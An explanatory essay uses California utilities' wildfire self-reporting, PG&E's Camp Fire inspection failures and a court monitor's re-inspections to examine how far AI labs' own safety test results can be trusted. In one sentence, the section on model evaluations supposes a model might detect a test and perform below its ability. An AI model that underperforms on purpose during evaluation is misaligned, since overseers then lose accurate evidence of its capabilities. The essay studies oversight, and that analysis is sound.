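# What California Utility Wildfire Self-Reporting Failures Suggest About AI Lab Self-Attestation

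## How utilities and AI labs report on their own safety

Self-attestation is a company's own statement that it meets a safety requirement, which a regulator or the public accepts without an outside check. California's electric utilities have relied partly on self-attestation for decades. They inspect their own power lines, keep the records and report each year on how many inspections they finished. Since 2015, power lines have caused six of the state's 20 most destructive wildfires, according to the California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (2022). The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now similarly write their own safety rules, test their own models and publish the results. The utilities' record is much longer, and courts, auditors and fire investigators have examined it in detail, so it offers evidence on how self-attestation can fail.

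### The utilities and their regulator

An investor-owned utility is a privately owned, state-regulated monopoly that supplies electricity. Six of them serve much of California, and the three largest are Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric. The governor appoints the five members of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides what these companies may charge and enforces safety rules. It does so in part through General Orders, which apply to many utilities at once and have the force of law. A second agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety), has overseen the utilities' wildfire mitigation plans since July 2021.

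General Order 95 governs how utilities build and maintain overhead lines, including clearances between wires and trees and minimum strengths for poles, towers and their hardware. The strength rule uses a safety factor, which is the load a part can bear divided by the load engineers expect it to carry. Under the 2012 text in the CPUC's *Appendix B*, a utility must replace or reinforce parts of the stronger grades before wear brings that factor below two-thirds of the figure for new construction. Where the order gives no specifics, the utility must follow "accepted good practice" for the local conditions.

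Much of this depends on the company's own judgment. When an inspector finds a defect that is serious but not an emergency, a "qualified company representative" sets the repair date within certain limits. The CPUC's *Incident Investigation Report* (2025) on the 2022 Mosquito Fire reproduces these limits. If the defect creates a fire risk, the company has at most six months to repair it in the most dangerous zone of the state's fire-threat map, and 12 months in the next zone down.

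General Order 165 governs inspections and treats distribution lines very differently from transmission lines. Distribution lines carry power to homes and businesses, while transmission lines carry it over long distances at high voltage, often on tall metal towers.

The CPUC's *General Order Number 165* (2017) defines the types of inspection required for distribution equipment and sets deadlines for them. A patrol inspection is "a simple visual inspection" meant to catch obvious problems, and a worker may do it while doing other work. In a detailed inspection, the worker examines each piece of equipment carefully, tests it where appropriate, and rates and records its condition. Utilities must patrol overhead lines every year in towns and in high fire-threat areas, and every two years in other rural areas. They must do detailed inspections of overhead equipment at least every five years. Older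 wooden poles also need an "intrusive" inspection, in which workers may dig around the pole or take samples.

Each July the utility reports on the previous year under penalty of perjury. The template in the order has one column for inspections due and one for inspections not completed, and each utility chooses what to count, such as circuits or pieces of equipment. The CPUC's web page *General Order 165 Annual Reports by Utilities* says the reports also cover equipment conditions and repairs, but the template has no column for either. A utility that finished every inspection on time could truthfully enter zero in the second column, even if its inspectors had overlooked problems.

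### Transmission lines and the utility's own procedures

The transmission part of General Order 165 is three sentences long. It requires each utility to "prepare and follow procedures" for inspection and maintenance and to keep records, and it allows CPUC staff to review both. The order sets no inspection intervals for transmission lines and does not define a detailed inspection of a tower. It does not require the CPUC to approve the procedures, and the annual reporting requirement is in the distribution part.

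Other rules fill some of the gap. Rule 31.2 of the CPUC's *General Order 95* requires utilities to inspect lines "frequently and thoroughly", including lines temporarily out of service, but refers to General Order 165 for the details on power lines. *CA Pub Util Code Section 348*, reproduced by Public.Law, also directs the Independent System Operator, which runs most of California's high-voltage grid, to adopt inspection and maintenance standards for the lines it controls. Still, a 2019 bill, listed on the legislation tracker LegiPlex, proposed making the CPUC write the missing schedule.

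A utility's procedures therefore matter a great deal. PG&E's *Transmission Patrols and Enhanced Inspection Frequency Guidelines* (2024) calls for a patrol of every structure each year, on foot, by vehicle or from the air, unless the structure gets a closer inspection that year. It also calls for detailed inspections, from the ground or by drone or helicopter, every three years in high-fire-risk areas. PG&E schedules climbing inspections, in which a worker goes up the structure to look at the hardware up close, for its 500-kilovolt towers. On lower-voltage lines it does them only "as triggered", meaning when some other sign calls for one. According to the procedure, different methods are good at finding different conditions. The choice of method thus partly determines what PG&E can find and report.

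PG&E has revised this system repeatedly since 2019, adding closer aerial inspections and using wildfire risk to choose which towers to inspect. Those changes look like improvements, but they also show that the company can rewrite the standard the state measures it against.

The CPUC punishes utilities for breaking their own procedures. A draft of its *Decision Approving Proposed Settlement Agreement with Modifications* lists 12 violations that CPUC staff found after the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Four were failures to follow PG&E's transmission procedures. CPUC investigators made similar findings under General Order 95 after the Mosquito Fire, which burned nearly 77,000 acres. They concluded that PG&E had not finished the tests its policies required on two switches on the pole where the fire probably began. They also found that a PG&E office that reviews inspectors' reports had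 canceled six repairs without the justification the policies required, though they did not blame the canceled repairs for the fire. The CPUC later settled the case for $22 million, of which up to $1 million pays for a third-party review of that office.

A utility with strict procedures therefore has more ways to break the law than one with lax procedures. A lax procedure is a violation only if the CPUC can show that it breaches one of the general rules, such as the duty to inspect thoroughly.

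### Paying for fires without fault

Utilities can also be sued for fire damage under a doctrine called inverse condemnation. In ordinary condemnation, a government takes private land for a public purpose and pays the owner. An owner who sues for inverse condemnation seeks compensation for property that a public project has allegedly already taken or damaged. California courts have applied the doctrine to privately owned utilities since a 1999 case against Southern California Edison. A homeowner has to show that the utility's equipment was a substantial cause of the damage, but not that the utility was careless, so a perfect inspection record is no defense. The doctrine covers only property, so a claim over a death or injury needs another legal ground, usually negligence.

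Courts reason that everyone who uses electricity should share the cost of the damage it does. But a utility needs the CPUC's permission to pass that cost on to customers, and the CPUC can refuse if the utility acted imprudently. Shareholders may then have to pay a large bill, which gives the utility a reason to look for its own defects whether or not anyone checks. No comparable rule covers AI labs in the United States, where a person harmed by a model generally has to prove negligence or a defective product.

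### What AI labs test and promise

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A lab's closest equivalent to a utility's line inspection is a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, to find out whether a new model could break into computer networks, a lab's testers build practice networks, give the model an attacker's tools and count how many networks it gets into. They then compare the result with a limit the lab set beforehand.

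The result of a model test, like that of a transmission tower inspection, depends on how closely the testers look. A short list of questions about hacking is closer to patrolling the line, and weeks of work by specialists with good tools are closer to climbing the tower. A low score is harder to interpret than a clean inspection. The model may lack the skill, but the testers may also have given it too little time, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

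A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. For example, a framework might cover a model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It would describe the tests for that ability and the safeguards that follow a positive result, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its files. It would usually also name the people who decide whether the model can be released. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, much as General Order 165 requires utilities to follow the procedures they write for their transmission lines.

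### Four levels of checking

Safety claims differ in who vouches for them. For example, a utility might have to inspect 1,000 wooden poles in a year and replace any that are rotten.

1. The company's own report. A manager signs a statement that crews inspected all 1,000 poles and replaced the 12 rotten ones. The regulator files it.
2. An auditor the company hires. The utility pays an engineering firm to go back to 50 of the poles. The utility agrees the scope of the work with the firm, sees the results first and decides whether to hire the firm again.
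3. An auditor someone else appoints. A court or an agency picks the firm, which chooses its own 50 poles and reports to whoever appointed it. The utility may still pay the bill.
4. Inspection by the regulator. State employees choose 50 poles, examine them and can fine the utility for what they find.

If a crew signed off on poles it never visited, the utility's own report probably won't reveal it, but a visit by a firm the utility hires, an auditor the government selects, or government inspectors might. Of these, the utility can most easily steer the hired firm away from the bad poles. For an AI lab, the equivalents would be its own published test results, a testing company it hires, an auditor a government selects, and government staff who test the model themselves.

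California uses four kinds of safety reporting and review for its utilities. The annual inspection report is a company's own report, but the threat of perjury and the CPUC's right to see the records make it somewhat stronger than a bare promise. For wildfire mitigation plans, state law calls for an independent evaluator to review whether the utility did what it promised. The utility hires the evaluator but must choose from a list that Energy Safety approves. A federal court appointed a monitor to check PG&E's work. The CPUC also audits utilities itself, district by district.

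Who checks a utility's work is a separate question from what standard they check it against. Even a state inspector will pass a pole that is rotten below ground if the inspector only compares the work with the utility's procedure, and that procedure never calls for digging at the base. To catch the rot, the inspector has to be free to dig or to say that the procedure is inadequate.

Inspections by the regulator also do little good if they have no consequences. The California State Auditor found that, as of November 2021, the CPUC had never penalized a violation that its safety staff found in an audit, though it had had the power to since 2014. A 2020 audit of one district found about 2,400 violations involving pole inspections, and the CPUC issued no fine. In 2021 the CPUC penalized a utility $2.5 million for nearly 55,000 violations of the same regulatory order. A CPUC manager told the auditor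 that penalties do not necessarily improve compliance. That may be true, but the CPUC did impose them after fires and injuries.

### Why regulators rely on self-reports

The best argument for self-reporting is that companies know their own systems. A utility has the maintenance history of each line and crews who have worked on it for years. The CPUC openly defers to that knowledge in its rules. The 2012 text in its *Appendix B* gave utilities a map of fire-threat zones and told them to use "their own expertise and judgment" to adjust the boundaries to local conditions. An AI lab's advantage over outsiders is probably larger. Anyone can see a power line from the road, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the lab gives them access.

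Agencies are also short of people. In the 2020–21 fiscal year, the CPUC had 581 staff to regulate electricity, gas, water, telephone and railroad companies. The six electric utilities employed more than 47,000 people and ran nearly 277,000 miles of line. If all 581 CPUC staff had only inspected power lines, each would have had about 475 miles to cover. Energy Safety had 30 employees in January 2022.

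The shortage shows in the audits. The CPUC's manual calls for an audit of every utility district within five years, but from 2016 through 2020 its staff audited fewer than 70% of the distribution districts. They missed parts of Butte, Shasta and Tehama counties, where major fires had burned before. The CPUC said wildfire investigations had taken up the auditors' time. The California State Auditor accepted this only in part, because the auditors had played a smaller role in those investigations from 2019 on.

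A shortage of staff does not by itself justify checking nothing, because a regulator can still check a sample. The argument that companies know their own systems best is stronger, but it assumes that they have looked. A utility that has not sent anyone up a tower in years may know little more than the CPUC about the hardware at the top, and can still report in good faith that the line is sound.

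## The Camp Fire and the inspections that missed a worn hook

By the fall of 2018, PG&E had patrolled its Caribou-Palermo transmission line every year and kept to its own schedule for closer inspections, but nobody had climbed tower 27/222 since at least 2001. On November 8, a worn steel hook on that tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which burned about 153,000 acres, destroyed 18,804 structures and killed 85 people in and around the town of Paradise.

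### How the hook failed

The fullest agreed account of the failure is the long list of facts that PG&E and the CPUC's safety staff attached to the CPUC's *Settlement Agreement* in December 2019. The line went into service in May 1921 and ran from a powerhouse at Caribou to a substation at Palermo. PG&E had replaced parts of it over the years, but some of the hardware may have been original. PG&E found in its files the first owner's drawing of a suspension hook, dated "10-11-12", apparently 1912.

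On a tower like this, each live wire hangs from a string of insulators that keeps the current out of the steel. A C-shaped hook at the top of the string passes through a hole in a plate on the tower's arm. When wind moves the wire, the hook rubs against the edge of the hole. Tower 27/222 also had a jumper, a length of live wire that carried one of the line's conductors from one side of the tower to the other. The hook that broke held up the jumper.

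The hook gave way at about 6:15 a.m. According to KQED (2019), the live jumper swung against the tower, and the arc between them provided the spark. Relays at both ends of the line detected the fault and cut the power within the same minute, so the protective equipment seems to have worked, but too late to prevent the fire. A PG&E employee saw fire near the tower at 6:30. Later that morning, a helicopter crew found the string of insulators dangling from the jumper.

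CPUC staff examined the broken end of the hook before CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, took it away. Part of the surface was smooth, which they attributed to long-term wear, and the rest was rough, where the last of the metal had snapped that morning. PG&E gave no opinion. Neither PG&E nor the CPUC had been able to test the metal or find the other piece of the hook by the time they settled.

Evidence from the rest of the line still makes it very likely that the hook wore down over a long time. A hook on another tower, 24/199, had lost more than half its metal where it touched the plate, and the worn surface was flat and smooth. PG&E's manual called for immediate repair for that much wear. After the fire, inspectors also found 13 dangerously worn hanger plates on the line, according to NBC Bay Area's *PG&E Inspections Flawed Before Camp Fire*.

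### Eighty-eight patrols and no climb

The log PG&E gave the CPUC lists 88 completed patrols and inspections of the line between January 2001 and October 2018, or nearly five a year. Most were quick looks from a helicopter or the ground, and many followed storms, fires or outages. The two detailed inspections, in 2009 and 2014, met the five-year interval in PG&E's manual.

None of these methods was well suited to finding a worn hook. Helicopter patrols look for obvious structural problems. For detailed inspections of this line, inspectors typically stood on the ground with binoculars. The metal was wearing away where the hook and the plate touched, so the two parts largely hid the damage from anyone below. Infrared cameras detect hot electrical parts, but the hook was on the tower side of the insulators and normally carried no current. Emergency patrols look for whatever caused an outage,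 and a worn hook causes no outage until it breaks.

On January 22, 2019, after the fire, climbers inspecting tower 27/221, the next one along, recorded plates that were "oblong and showing signs of corrosion", presumably from wear. A week later, a drone team inspected the same tower and listed rust, dirty insulators, a buried footing and a missing danger sign, but no misshapen plates. One tower doesn't prove much, but the result is what you would expect if some damage is only easy to see up close.

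CPUC staff were less forgiving, calling the aerial inspections "not thorough" because the crews had missed significant wear on both towers 27/222 and 24/199. If a careful crew could have seen the wear from the air, the problem was careless work, and better training might have fixed it. I find it more convincing that the inspection method was at fault, because so many patrols over 17 years missed the wear.

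A comparison by the engineering firm Exponent supports this. From 2001 until the fire, PG&E inspected the Caribou-Palermo line about as often as the other lines in the study, and its inspectors reported about as many serious problems per tower, so the line looked average in the inspection records. After the fire, PG&E inspected the lines more closely and found more serious problems on the Caribou-Palermo line than on any of the others. It and two neighboring lines in the Feather River Canyon had serious wear in this kind of hardware at over three times the rate of the next-worst line.

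Exponent linked the hook wear to the line's age, its design, the old inspection methods and long hours of fairly strong wind. It found no apparent link with the strongest gusts, so extra patrols after storms were unlikely to help much.

A climbing inspection might have helped, but PG&E's manual called for one on a 115-kilovolt line only if a specific condition triggered it. CPUC staff argued that tower 27/222 had such a condition. Someone had added new hanger plates to two of its arms, possibly before 2000, and the original holes beside them were visibly worn. Staff said the same wear could recur on the new plates, and that company policy called for a climb where problems recur. PG&E disputed this.

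The staff's reading of the policy seems reasonable to me, but the episode shows a weakness in triggers. PG&E could not find any record of when the new plates were installed. Whoever installed them presumably knew about the wear, but the people who scheduled inspections 15 or 20 years later never learned of it. Someone had to notice the wear again before the policy could help, and it was easiest to notice from up on the tower.

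Other people at PG&E had worried about the line. An Associated Press story in KPBS's *Profits Over Safety* (2020) describes a grand jury's findings. In 2007 an engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of the line and called its failure "imminent". PG&E set aside $200,000 and dropped the project in 2009. In December 2012 one tower collapsed and dragged down four more. An engineer recommended inspecting the other towers, but PG&E didn't. ABC10's *PG&E knew old power line parts had 'severe wear'* describes a report on worn parts from old lines, which PG&E's laboratory produced months before the fire.

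This complicates the argument that regulators should defer to companies because companies know their own systems. Some of PG&E's engineers knew the line was in poor shape, but the inspection records, which an outside reader would have seen, contained no sign of it. As far as the agreed facts show, the patrol records were not false.

PG&E did order a detailed climbing inspection of every steel tower on the line in June 2018, as part of an effort to assess several transmission lines. Crews climbed about 80 towers between September 19 and November 5, but they had not reached tower 27/222 when its hook broke on November 8.

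### The twelve violations

CPUC staff listed 12 violations in the *Motion of the Safety and Enforcement Division to Expand the Proceeding Scope* (2019). The legal headings overlap a good deal, and the worn hook on tower 24/199 accounts for three of the violations. The table groups the violations by what went wrong and gives PG&E's position in the settlement.

| What went wrong | What CPUC staff found | PG&E's position |
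|---|---|---|
| Hazard not detected | Did not replace the hook on 27/222 before its safety factor fell below the legal minimum | Disputed |
| Hazard not detected | Did not maintain that hook for its intended use | Disputed |
| Hazard not detected | Did not inspect 27/222 thoroughly, and missed an immediate hazard | Disputed |
| Hazard not detected | Did not maintain 24/199 for its intended use | Disputed |
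| Hazard not detected | Did not inspect 24/199 thoroughly, and missed an immediate hazard | Disputed |
| Hazard not detected | Did not find and fix the hook on 24/199 as company procedures required | Disputed |
| Hazard not detected | Did not have an effective inspection and maintenance program for transmission lines | Disputed |
| Procedure not followed | Did not climb 27/222 when its condition called for a climb | Disputed |
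| Procedure not followed | Gave a loose anchor on 27/221 too low a priority | Disputed |
| Procedure not followed | Used an outdated form for climbing inspections | Not contested |
| Record missing or late | Did not record why a repair on 27/222 was late | Not contested |
| Record missing or late | Reported a possible second ignition point late | Not contested |

PG&E disputed all seven violations involving undetected hazards but neither of the two involving records. This is not very surprising, since anyone can check whether a file contains a reason for a delay, but it takes judgment to decide whether an inspector should have noticed a worn hook. Under the settlement, not contesting a violation is not an admission that it happened. The CPUC never ruled on the disputed violations because the case settled.

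Inspectors found only one of the hazards described here, a loose anchor on the tower next to 27/222. The anchor stops a string of insulators from moving too far. PG&E found the problem on September 11, 2018 and gave itself 12 months to fix it, though CPUC staff considered it an immediate hazard. After the fire, PG&E's inspectors found three anchor problems on the line and marked them all for immediate repair. More frequent inspections would not have solved this problem, because PG&E also decided how serious each finding was.

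The late repair involved a connector on tower 27/222, a different part from the hook. PG&E issued the work order in 2009, set a deadline of November 2015 and finished the work in June 2016. Its procedures required a note explaining any missed deadline, but there wasn't one.

The late report concerned a distribution line near Concow, where CAL FIRE identified a second ignition point. The line lost power at 6:45 on the morning of the fire, and the next day a PG&E employee found a pole and equipment on the ground. Utilities have two to four hours to report such an incident to the CPUC. PG&E reported this one on November 16, the day after CAL FIRE mentioned a possible second origin at a press conference. PG&E does not accept that there was a second ignition.

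Crews used the March 2016 version of the climbing inspection form throughout, although PG&E had published a new one in its technical library on September 1, 2018, more than two weeks before the climbs began. PG&E maintained that the new form did not take effect until November 30, but it did not contest the violation.

The old inspection form had a line for wear on some steel hardware, but none for hooks. A completed copy attached to the settlement includes a check that "working eyes and shackles" are free of wear. A working eye is the hole that a hook hangs from, so a climber who took that line seriously would have looked in the right place. But the section headed "hardware" and "insulators" covers only the insulators and their caps, and a climber could fill in every box on the form without examining a hook. NBC Bay Area reported that CPUC staff objected that the form had no category for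 steel hardware and wondered whether climbers had been checking it at all. That objection slightly overstates the gap.

### Eight towers that passed and then failed

CPUC staff concluded that inspectors could have found the worn hook in time by climbing the tower. That depends on how well they inspected towers when they climbed them, and the fall 2018 climbs provide some evidence of this.

NBC Bay Area (2019) compared 11,260 PG&E reports of significant problems that inspectors found after the fire with climbing reports from shortly before the fire on 79 Caribou-Palermo towers. It identified eight towers that had passed the earlier inspection and failed a later one. One was tower 11-99, which a crew had found in "overall great condition" ten days before the fire, noting that it had recently been painted. PG&E inspected the tower twice after the fire and found immediate hazards both times,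 including a badly deteriorated arm.

PG&E said a problem might have developed or become more visible since the earlier inspection, or the new methods might have given inspectors a better view. Catherine Sandoval, a former CPUC commissioner, said the first inspection "certainly wasn't done to levels necessary to keep us safe".

I think Sandoval is probably right about tower 11-99. A steel arm doesn't normally go from great to badly deteriorated in a few weeks, and the crew that climbed the tower had a good view of the arm. At least some of PG&E's climbing inspections seem to have passed towers with serious defects. This weakens the claim that a climb would have prevented the fire. If a crew had climbed tower 27/222 in October with the same form and habits, they might have passed it too.

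We can't tell from this comparison how often this happened, because the 11,260 reports all describe problems and would leave out a tower that passed both times. "Eight out of eight failed" is not a failure rate. NBC Bay Area reported that crews climbed every tower on the line after the fire. If that included all 79 towers with earlier reports, then about 10% of them passed before the fire and had a significant problem after it, which is still a lot but far below 100%.

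The comparison also cannot show whether the earlier inspectors were careless or the standards changed. Between the two rounds, PG&E introduced electronic checklists, drone photographs and a central team to review findings. The inspectors also knew that a broken part on this line had just killed dozens of people, and some may have reported defects they would have let pass in October. A fairer test would send a second crew up the same towers within days, with the same form and without telling them what the first crew had found.

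AI labs could face the same difficulty. If a model does something dangerous that it had seemed unable to do in testing, the lab will probably test it again with more effort and better methods. A worse result on the second test won't show whether the original testers were careless or had used the best methods available at the time.

PG&E had far more data on this than the reporters did. Climbing and drone inspections after the fire found 524 problems on the Caribou-Palermo line, 29 of which needed immediate repair, and thousands more elsewhere. The CPUC asked PG&E which of the problems on the line its earlier inspections should have caught, and whether it had studied the question. PG&E replied in August 2019 that it had done no such study. Without one, the company could hardly have known how far to trust an inspection that found no problems.

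One of PG&E's changes after the fire made its inspections easier to check by requiring inspectors to record a finding for every component on a tower, including those that needed no repair. The earlier routine inspections didn't require this, so if a tower's record didn't mention the hooks, a reader couldn't tell whether the inspector had found them sound or hadn't looked at them.

### What PG&E paid

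In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The Butte County district attorney left out the 85th death because he could not prove the company had caused it. PG&E was fined $3.5 million, or about $42,000 for each death charged, and paid another $500,000 toward the cost of the investigation. Prosecutors considered charging individuals but decided they lacked the evidence, so nobody went to prison. PG&E was already on probation for federal felonies connected to a 2010 explosion of one of its gas pipelines in San Bruno, which killed eight people.

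The CPUC's penalty was much larger. In May 2020 its commissioners unanimously approved $1.937 billion, a record for the agency, for the Camp Fire and the 2017 fires together. Of this, $1.823 billion was wildfire-related spending that PG&E could not pass on to its customers. The other $114 million was for safety projects and corrective actions. The total in the CPUC's draft decision is $2.137 billion because it includes a $200 million fine, which the commissioners permanently suspended.

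PG&E was then in bankruptcy and had argued that the fine could endanger $9 billion of financing it needed to exit bankruptcy. Commissioner Clifford Rechtschaffen called this "a credible threat" but admitted that the outcome would be "deeply unsatisfying to many", according to Utility Dive (2020). Mark Toney, head of the consumer group The Utility Reform Network, accused the CPUC of caving in to PG&E's demands.

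The $1.937 billion probably overstates what the penalty cost PG&E. The Utility Reform Network and other critics argued that the CPUC might not have let the company charge customers for some of this spending anyway, and the draft decision acknowledges the uncertainty. CBS News' *California Public Utilities Commission Hits PG&E With $1.9 Billion Penalty For Wildfires* reported that PG&E also expected to deduct $1.675 billion from its taxable income. But the CPUC required PG&E to give customers the tax savings on operating expenses, which the company estimated at $425.5 million.

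PG&E's largest cost by far was the $25.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires, about 13 times the CPUC's penalty. Inverse condemnation should have given the company a strong reason to look for worn hooks, but PG&E didn't climb the tower to check them. Perhaps its managers thought a fire this bad was too unlikely to plan for, or perhaps the warnings never reached anyone who could weigh them against the cost of climbing. Either way, the threat of having to pay so much did not make up for weak inspections.

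The draft decision holds it against PG&E that the violations "only came to light after the ignition of deadly and catastrophic fires", but the CPUC's own staff had not found them earlier either. Some projects in the settlement address this gap, including three years of independent wildfire safety audits, funded with $6 million. PG&E also agreed to develop recommendations for revising General Order 165.

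The CPUC also ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay for an independent analysis of what caused the fires. Envista Forensics began the work in July 2021, more than two and a half years after the Camp Fire. Its *Root Cause Analysis* (2022) lists poor maintenance as a root cause in 75% of the 20 ignitions it covers and poor equipment inspections in less than 2%. Those figures are of limited use here because 18 of the ignitions were on distribution lines and a hidden worn part could reasonably count as a maintenance failure.

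Envista also had trouble getting evidence. It had no physical evidence to examine, and many of the PG&E employees involved had left. Envista asked for PG&E's analyses of the circuits involved in the fires, but PG&E did not provide them. Nor did PG&E make anyone who had worked directly on those analyses available for an interview.

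## What a court-appointed monitor found when it checked Pacific Gas and Electric's work

Envista had to rely on whatever PG&E gave it. Mark Filip, a former federal judge and deputy attorney general whom a federal court had appointed to monitor PG&E, had much better access. From May 2019, his team visited power lines unannounced to check tree work that the company had recorded as finished. PG&E largely met the numerical targets in its wildfire plans during those years, but Filip's team found that PG&E's contractors had missed many dangerous trees and, until 2021, had done much of their work in places the company considered less risky.

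### Why PG&E had a monitor

In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of six felonies connected to the San Bruno gas pipeline explosion. Five involved poor records in its gas operations, according to Courthouse News, and the sixth was obstructing the federal investigation. PG&E's five-year probation began in January 2017, and the court appointed Filip that year to monitor its gas operations and ethics program.

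After the fires of 2017 and 2018, Judge William Alsup, who had taken over the case, extended Filip's job as monitor to cover wildfires. In April 2019 he ordered PG&E to obey the tree-clearance laws, meet the targets in its wildfire plan and keep accurate records of its tree work. He told Filip to make regular, unannounced inspections. Filip could not fine PG&E, but he reported to Alsup, who could change the terms of its probation. In August 2020 Alsup changed them to require PG&E to hire about 30 inspectors of its own to oversee its tree contractors.

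### How the team re-inspected finished work

PG&E already trimmed trees along its lines every year. In December 2018 it began a more thorough program, enhanced vegetation management. It planned to extend the program to all 25,500 miles of its distribution lines in high-fire-threat areas. An inspector marked dangerous trees and branches, a crew cut them, and a verification team reviewed the result. PG&E measured the program's progress in miles.

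Filip's team then re-inspected a sample of the finished miles, working in pairs of one certified arborist and one lawyer from Filip's firm, according to KQED's *PG&E 'Falling Short' in Removing Hazardous Trees Near Power Lines*. They looked for trees likely to fall on the line, branches too close to it and branches hanging over it, and compared what they saw with PG&E's instructions to its contractors. By late July 2019 they had covered about 71 miles and listed nearly 3,300 trees that the contractors should have cut or considered cutting. Courthouse News' *PG&E Overhauls Wildfire Prevention Work After Scathing Report* adds that they found 127 problems with trees that had already been through PG&E's final verification. PG&E's checkers were evidently missing some of the same problems as its crews.

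In October 2020 Filip gave Alsup a simpler measure, missed hazards per mile. It was 11.4 from May to July 2019, 1.1 from September to December that year, and 4.82 in 2020 up to that point. He wrote that the improvement had "at best, plateaued", and that the work might have gotten worse. PG&E replied that it did not believe overall quality had declined, though it accepted that Filip had found missed trees, according to Courthouse News.

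Filip's final report contains data that can test this. Alsup attached it to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021). The table compares the miles PG&E passed as complete with what Filip's team found. The last three rows are calculated from the report's counts.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021, to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles PG&E passed as complete | 2,499 | 1,878 | 1,304 |
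| Miles Filip's team re-inspected | 324 (fall only) | 42 | 200 |
| Trees it checked | 25,165 | 11,280 | 32,269 |
| Misses it found | 355 | 149 | 154 |
| Trees per mile | 78 | 268 | 162 |
| Misses per mile | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Misses per 1,000 trees | 14 | 13 | 5 |

On this evidence, PG&E was right that its work had not become worse. Misses per mile tripled between fall 2019 and 2020, but so did trees per mile, and the miss rate per tree hardly changed. Filip had suggested that the 2019 figure might have looked good partly because PG&E had counted stretches of line with few trees or none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn't prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says*.

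The steep drop during 2019 is also hard to interpret. PG&E retrained its contractors that summer, which probably helped, but it also rewrote the instructions that Filip's team used as its standard. At 11.4 hazards per mile, the team would have found about 1,500 on the 130 miles it covered that summer, less than half the number it had already listed on 71 miles, so the later figure must leave out many of the trees on the original list. Most of the trees on that list belonged to ten fire-prone species that PG&E had planned to remove if they could reach a line, and PG&E may have dropped some of them from the new instructions.

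Filip did not think a miss rate of about 1.5% was good enough, and doubted that a maker of car brakes would accept it. He also criticized PG&E's standard for routine work, under which the company removed a hazardous tree only if the tree might fail within a year. He wanted a wider margin.

### What 300 clean trees would show

Filip's team could visit only a small part of PG&E's system, but an inspector can learn a lot about a large system from a small, properly picked sample.

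Suppose PG&E says it has dealt with every dangerous tree on a list of 100,000. An auditor picks 300 of them at random, visits each one and finds nothing wrong. If PG&E had missed 1% of the trees, the chance of 300 picks all being fine would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher miss rate would make a clean result less likely still. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

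Dividing three by the number of clean items gives roughly the same limit. With 3,000 clean trees, it falls to about 0.1%. The size of the whole list hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample. A regulator with few staff can therefore learn almost as much from 300 visits when the list has ten million trees as when it has 100,000.

An auditor needs a complete list to sample from, and PG&E's lists had gaps. In July 2021, PG&E added 41,000 structures to that year's inspection plan, largely because its records had been incomplete. About a third of the maps in its tree-work database were still the inaccurate versions from 2019. If a stretch of line is missing from the map, the auditor will never select it, and PG&E's own crews may never visit it.

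The 300 trees also have to be chosen at random. If PG&E picked them, it could pick ones it knew were fine. If the auditor looked for problems, she would probably find more of them, but she couldn't say how common they were. She also couldn't just check the first 300 trees along one line, because the same crew probably worked on all of them.

Filip's percentages don't fully meet these conditions, because his team checked whole stretches of line and pandemic travel limits kept the 2020 sample small. The team still estimated that PG&E had missed about 60,000 trees across its high-threat areas in 2021. That is close to the result of multiplying 25,500 miles by the 2.3 misses per mile the team found on lines outside the enhanced program. The estimate is good enough to show that a miss rate of 1% or 2% can leave tens of thousands of dangerous trees standing, but the true number could be quite different.

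An AI lab's testers can try 300 harmful requests and get 300 refusals, but nobody has a list of everything users might ask, and the lab would struggle to make one. It could draw at random from past conversations, but it would learn little about requests that nobody has made yet.

### False records and honest misses

On July 12, 2019, Filip's team told PG&E about a tree within inches of a live wire. The tree had been touching the wire in gusts of wind, and some of its leaves had burned. An inspector had selected the tree for work in November 2018, and a tree company reported in February 2019 that it had done the work, but it had not. Filip called the report a "false certification".

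False records had already been a larger problem in PG&E's gas business. A utility has a short deadline to mark where its underground pipes run before anyone digs nearby. CPUC investigators alleged in 2018 that PG&E had too few people for this work between 2012 and 2017, and that employees under pressure falsified records to make late jobs look on time.

People who falsify records know the truth, so investigators may be able to get it from them or from their emails, and the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to stop. An inspector who overlooks a rotten trunk doesn't know anything is wrong, so the only way to catch the error is to look at the tree again.

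A second inspection will also catch a false record, but it won't necessarily show why the record is false. In October 2020, Filip's team found another tree with singed leaves that PG&E should have removed in August. Nobody had lied about this one. An inspector had twice flagged it as urgent, but he couldn't access the database that generated urgent work orders, so no crew received one. PG&E removed the tree within 24 hours of hearing from Filip and later built an app that let any tree worker create urgent work orders.

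In 2018 PG&E worried that employees had canceled gas leak reports without evidence that the leaks had stopped. It re-inspected about 47,600 of them. It then took so long to set up an office to review cancellations that it had to recheck another 8,000. The employees may have been right about most of the leaks, but PG&E couldn't tell from its records.

### Miles instead of risk

PG&E's target for enhanced tree work was a number of miles, so the company had a reason to choose miles it could finish quickly. Filip reported in October 2020 that, according to a preliminary analysis, 57% of the miles PG&E had covered that year needed no tree work. Courthouse News reported that the share had been 92% through November 2019 before dropping to 77%.

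These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Someone has to inspect a mile to learn that its trees are safe, and a mile might have nothing to cut because earlier crews maintained it well.

By PG&E's own risk rankings, 18.6% of the miles it completed in 2019 were among the riskiest 10% in its high-threat areas. In 2020 only 6.3% were, less than the roughly 10% it could have expected from choosing miles at random. PG&E still beat its state-approved target of 1,800 miles that year, which Filip called "formalistic compliance".

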